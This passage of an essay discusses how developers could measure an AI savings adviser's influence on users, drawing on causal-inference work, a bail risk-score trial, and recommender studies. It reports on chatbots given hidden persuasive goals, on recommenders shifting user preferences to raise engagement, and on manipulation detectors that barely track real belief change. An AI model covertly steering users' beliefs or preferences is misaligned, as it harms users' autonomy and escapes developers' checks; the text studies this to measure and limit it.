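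Knowing more about users can narrow the range. Suppose half are risk-tolerant, and the explanation raises their purchase rate from 70% to 90% and the cautious half's from 10% to 50%. The overall rates are still 40% and 70%, but the explanation persuaded between 20% and 30% of the risk-tolerant users and between 40% and 50% of the cautious ones to buy, or between 30% and 40% of all users.

Even the results of every possible experiment wouldn't determine the exact figure. Shpitser and Pearl credit this result to a 2005 paper they wrote with Chen Avin. It can be proved by describing two worlds where every experiment gives the same results but the exact figure differs. In the first world, half of users always buy the fund and half never do, so the explanation changes nobody's decision. In the second, half buy it only if the adviser stays silent and half only if they get the explanation, so the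 explanation changes everybody's decision. Every experiment on the advice finds that 50% buy in both worlds.

### Judges with and without a risk score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a large trial that withheld advice at random. The data cover 9,855 cases in which judges in four Utah counties decided whether to demand cash bail from newly arrested people. In about half of the cases, the judge saw a risk assessment with a recommendation, and in the rest the judge decided without it. The software produced a recommendation in every case, so the researchers also know what the judges who decided without it would have seen.

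The paper's counts give these rates of release without cash bail:

| Cases | Assessment withheld | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Recommendation was release | 20% | 28% |
| Recommendation was not release | 15% | 16% |

The assessment made judges more lenient on average, mostly when it recommended release. By the same reasoning as for the savings adviser, it moved between 5.3% and 23.6% of cases to release.

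With little extra work, a chatbot developer could copy the practice of recording the hidden recommendation. The savings adviser would draft its reply as usual, and the app would sometimes store the draft without showing it. The developer could then compare users who were shown hype with users whose hype draft was withheld. This comparison separates the two unknown shares in the earlier equation, even if nobody recorded why the adviser chose hype.

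Imai and colleagues also want to score decisions by what would have happened otherwise. If a judge demands bail and there is no new arrest, the bail may have prevented a crime, or the defendant might not have committed one anyway. They would score the second case lower, but nobody can see both outcomes for one defendant. They show that they can still calculate the average score if the score is a sum of two parts, one depending on the outcome of the decision taken and the other on the outcome of the alternative. They must also assume that they observed everything that affected both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. They think this assumption is plausible because the judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and they obtained those files.

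The same logic limits what the developer of a savings adviser can reward. If a score adds one term for the user's choice with advice and another for their choice without it, the developer can easily estimate its average, because each term depends only on data from one group, either the users who got advice or those who didn't. A penalty for each user whose decision the advice changed depends on both of that user's choices, so withholding advice from some users gives only bounds on the average penalty.

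### Users who had advice yesterday

The Utah trial assigned defendants, not judges, to the two conditions, so the same judge could see the assessment in one case and not in the next. The analysis assumes that seeing it in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. But a judge who has read hundreds of assessments may have learned what they usually recommend. The "withheld" column would then contain decisions by judges who are used to the software, not by judges who have never had it.

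In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They separate four effects, which we can illustrate with made-up figures for the savings adviser.

| Months 1 to 5 | Month 6 | Share buying the fund in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | 40% |
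| Silence | Hype | 90% |
| Hype | Hype | 95% |
| Hype | Silence | 75% |

The immediate effect of hearing hype for the first time is 50 points. Getting used to it adds another 5, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, for a global effect of 55. The share is also 35 points higher among users who have just lost the adviser than among users who never had it. They call this difference the skilling effect because, in their setting, it measures whether people decide better or worse on their own after a period of assistance. A developer who silences the adviser for a month among regular users will therefore record an "unaided" share of 75%, nearly twice the true 40%.

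Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or lose it partway through. A developer could keep following the people who lost it to see how long the tool's influence lasts.

Many trials randomize each decision separately, which can give misleading results even when people return to normal as soon as the tool is gone. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and people who always have it become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it than newcomers are. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial that shows the tool in a random half of decisions underestimates the benefit of constant use by 6 percentage points, because its participants' tendency to follow the tool rises only half as much.

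Their design avoids this error but needs more people, because each comparison uses only some of them. In one set of simulations, it became the more accurate design at about 175 participants when the habit was that strong, and at about 3,700 when the habit was a quarter as strong. The design also assumes a fixed tool that gives one recommendation at a time, whereas a chatbot may adapt to its user. For a chatbot, new users are the best source of unaided choices, but only for their first decision.

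### Effects that travel along some routes only

Besides the unaided choice, a path-specific objective requires an estimate of how a user would react to the advice if it had not changed their preferences. For a single step, a developer could measure the preferences of users who received no advice, find out how people with each set of preferences react to the advice, and combine the two. This works if no unrecorded factor affects both the preferences and the reaction.

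Over several steps, even perfect experiments may not be enough. Suppose the first month's advice affects how confident a user feels. Confidence makes users invest boldly, which the developer wants to count, and later gives them a taste for risk, which the developer wants to leave out. Users are satisfied if they invest boldly and like risk, or invest cautiously and dislike it. Half of the users who get silence end up confident, and so do half of those who get the explanation. Since investing and taste both follow confidence, everyone in both groups is satisfied.

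The path-specific calculation combines the confidence users have after the explanation with the taste they would have had after silence. If the explanation changes nobody's confidence, the two match and 100% are satisfied. If it makes every confident user unsure and every unsure user confident, they never match and 0% are satisfied. No experiment can tell these cases apart, because half of users are confident either way. The difficulty arises because the calculation uses two levels of confidence for the same person at once, one for investing and another for developing a taste. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's 2005 paper deals with effects of this kind.

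Extra assumptions can restore an answer:

- If the explanation never lowers anyone's confidence, it must have left everyone's unchanged, because the share of confident users is the same. The answer is then 100%.
- If confidence affects only investing or only taste, nobody needs two levels of it.
- If every effect is linear, Shpitser and Pearl note, experiments can settle every counterfactual question.

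In the linear case, the developer multiplies the effects along each route. Suppose the explanation raises confidence by 2 points, and each point of confidence raises the rating by 0.3 through investing. The permitted effect is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose each point of confidence also raises the taste for risk by 0.5 points, and each point of taste raises the rating by 0.2. The excluded effect is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. But a linear model can't represent the problem in the example, where boldness suits some tastes and not others. Linearity therefore seems a poor assumption for advice, whose value usually depends on who receives it.

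### Counterfactuals that an experimenter can sample

A suitably designed experiment can sample some counterfactuals directly, even though no one can go back and treat the same person again under the same conditions. Arvind Raghavan and Elias Bareinboim have studied which counterfactuals have this property, called realizability. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) use realizability to decide which actions a learning system should consider. They note that in some systems, different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input.

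Suppose the savings adviser's message goes both to the user and to a program that sets the monthly transfer. The developer could show the user the explanation while sending the program the hype, and so observe a combination that never occurs in normal use. Nobody can separate the effects of the user's confidence this way, because investing and taste both depend on the same confidence in one mind. Park and Lee warn that a counterfactual can have an exact mathematical definition and still be impossible to test.

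An experimenter can also record a decision just before the person carries it out. In 2015, Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl applied this to gamblers choosing between slot machines. If the experimenter notes which machine each gambler is about to play and then assigns a machine at random, the experiment directly samples a counterfactual quantity, which is how well one machine pays people who were about to play another.

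### Asking for the plan first

An adviser can do something similar by asking users what they intend to do before it says anything. Suppose 1,000 users answer, of whom 400 plan to buy the fund and 600 plan to choose the account. After the explanation, 360 of the 600 switch to the fund and 60 of the 400 switch to the account, so 700 users buy the fund, as before. If the plans are what users would have done unaided, the developer now knows that the explanation moved 36% of all users to the fund and 6% to the account. From the totals alone, the developer could tell only that it moved between 30% and 60% to the fund.

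People don't always carry out their plans. The developer can check how often this happens by asking a random group of users what they plan to do and then giving them no advice. If a tenth of them do something else, a similar share of the apparent switches after the explanation may have nothing to do with the advice.

A harder problem is that the question may change the answer. Someone who has just typed "fixed-rate account" may think it over more carefully, or may stick to the plan to avoid seeming inconsistent. A question that names two products also suggests that these are the sensible options. To measure such effects, the developer needs groups that never hear the question. With invented results, the full design looks like this:

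| | Silence | Accurate explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 40% buy the fund | 70% buy the fund | 30 points |
| Question first | 43% buy the fund | 64% buy the fund | 21 points |

Here the question raises unaided purchases slightly and makes users more resistant to the explanation. The records of stated plans would then predict users' unaided choices fairly well but understate the adviser's influence on users who weren't asked. If the two rows matched, the developer could be more confident that asking the question doesn't change what users do, although opposite effects on different users might still cancel out.

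Even with these flaws, asking users for their plan before advising them seems to me the most useful addition to an adviser's ordinary logs. It takes a few seconds, doesn't deprive anyone of advice, and records what each user planned before the advice, which no later analysis can recover. It works best for users who already have a plan. Many people ask for advice because they don't have one, and pressing them for a plan may lead them to invent one. Asking also can't remove carry-over from earlier advice, since a regular user's plan may come from what the adviser said last month.

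### Predicting how far a conversation moved someone

If nobody recorded the user's views beforehand, a model might still estimate from the transcript how much the conversation changed them. Data from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) show how hard this is. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then discussed a related question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign.

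The researchers gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the typical error was 20 to 22 points. Since the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Adding the participants' demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

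Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse. Shen and colleagues tried several, and most of the scores had almost no relation to how far beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. A tool can flag manipulative phrases that had no effect and miss a quiet suggestion that worked.

The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind current ones, which would probably do better. But the developer's problem is also harder than the study's. The models were given each person's rating before the conversation and had to predict the rating after it, whereas a developer with ordinary logs sees at most the person's final view and has to infer the initial one. The study also had no group that rated the statement twice without a conversation, so some of the measured change may come from people placing the slider differently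 the second time.

### Learning how preferences change

A recommender's logs contain long histories for each user, which may reveal how preferences develop. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using them to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before anyone releases it:

1. A model reads what a user has seen and chosen so far, and guesses their current preferences.
2. An assumed rule turns that guess into a predicted choice. The rule is that people are more likely to pick items they value more. Training adjusts the guesses until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.
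3. To test a new recommender, the developer lets it select items for a simulated user, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats.
4. The developer compares the resulting preferences with both kinds of safe shift, no change and the changes under random recommendations, and can penalize departures from them in training.

They tested this on artificial users to check the estimates against the true preferences. After learning from 7,500 histories of ten steps each, the model predicted fairly well how preferences would develop under random recommendations, a policy it had not seen in training. The researchers also trained two long-horizon recommenders entirely inside the learned simulation and scored them with the true preferences.

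| Value of users' choices | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By their current preferences | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| By their starting preferences | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| By the preferences they would have under random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Total | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Total as the learned model estimated it | 7.17 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 14% and led to choices that users would also have valued with their earlier preferences. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate of the total for the one without a penalty was more than twice the actual value. A developer who approved any recommender with an estimated total above 5 would therefore have released that recommender.

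The estimates depend on the rule in the second step, because nobody observes preferences directly. They held up when Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a somewhat inaccurate rule. Worse rules also predicted choices less well, so a developer would have some warning. But real people may depart from the rule in ways that don't make its predictions worse. The starting preferences may also include the effects of earlier recommendations, as they did for the click predictor that learned from long panda sessions.

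### When choices fit two explanations

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some departures leave no trace at all. Their user repeatedly chooses between options, notices whether each attempt succeeds, and picks each option as often as they believe it to be the best. A biased user misperceives some results. If $\mu$ is an option's true success rate, $u$ the chance of seeing a success as a success and $v$ the chance of mistaking a failure for one, then the option appears to succeed at the rate

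$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose someone tries two budgeting methods, which work in 50% and 70% of months. They recognize a good month 90% of the time and mistake a bad month for a good one 20% of the time. To them, the methods seem to work in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69% of months. If an unbiased user starts with the same beliefs and has methods that work 55% and 69% of the time, every sequence of choices, however long, is equally likely for both users. An observer who sees only choices therefore can't tell the two users apart better than chance, and in the paper's simulations several classifiers were right 50% of the time.

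The theorem is about observers who can't see results. A savings company knows how its funds performed, so it could often tell the two users apart. It is less likely to know whether a budget made someone's month easier, and a chatbot that gives relationship advice has even less information about results. In those cases, a perfect record of unaided choices would be enough to learn the choice version of the counterfactual target but not the informed version, which requires separating what people want from what they have misperceived.

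Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias. In their model, the more a biased person believes in an option, the more often they see its failures as successes, so they can get stuck with a bad option forever. The observer can test for this by making the person's favorite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one misreads the failures and keeps choosing it.

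In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row made the two types' next choices almost completely different. In a gentler version, the observer waits for the user to pick the option and stops once an unbiased user would have changed their mind. This version took 27 rounds but cut an unbiased user's failures from about 16 to about 10. The test can fail when the misperception is fixed, as in the budgeting example, and it is unknown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

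For someone who budgets monthly, 16 failures in a row would mean more than a year of sabotage. Biechy and colleagues consider even that many failures far too disruptive for real use and say that nobody should fabricate results. They recommend low-stakes tests, with the user's consent, that rely on evidence the user can verify. The savings adviser could show people an accurate record of their own past months and see whether they change methods. But showing the record would be advice, so their next choice would no longer be unaided.
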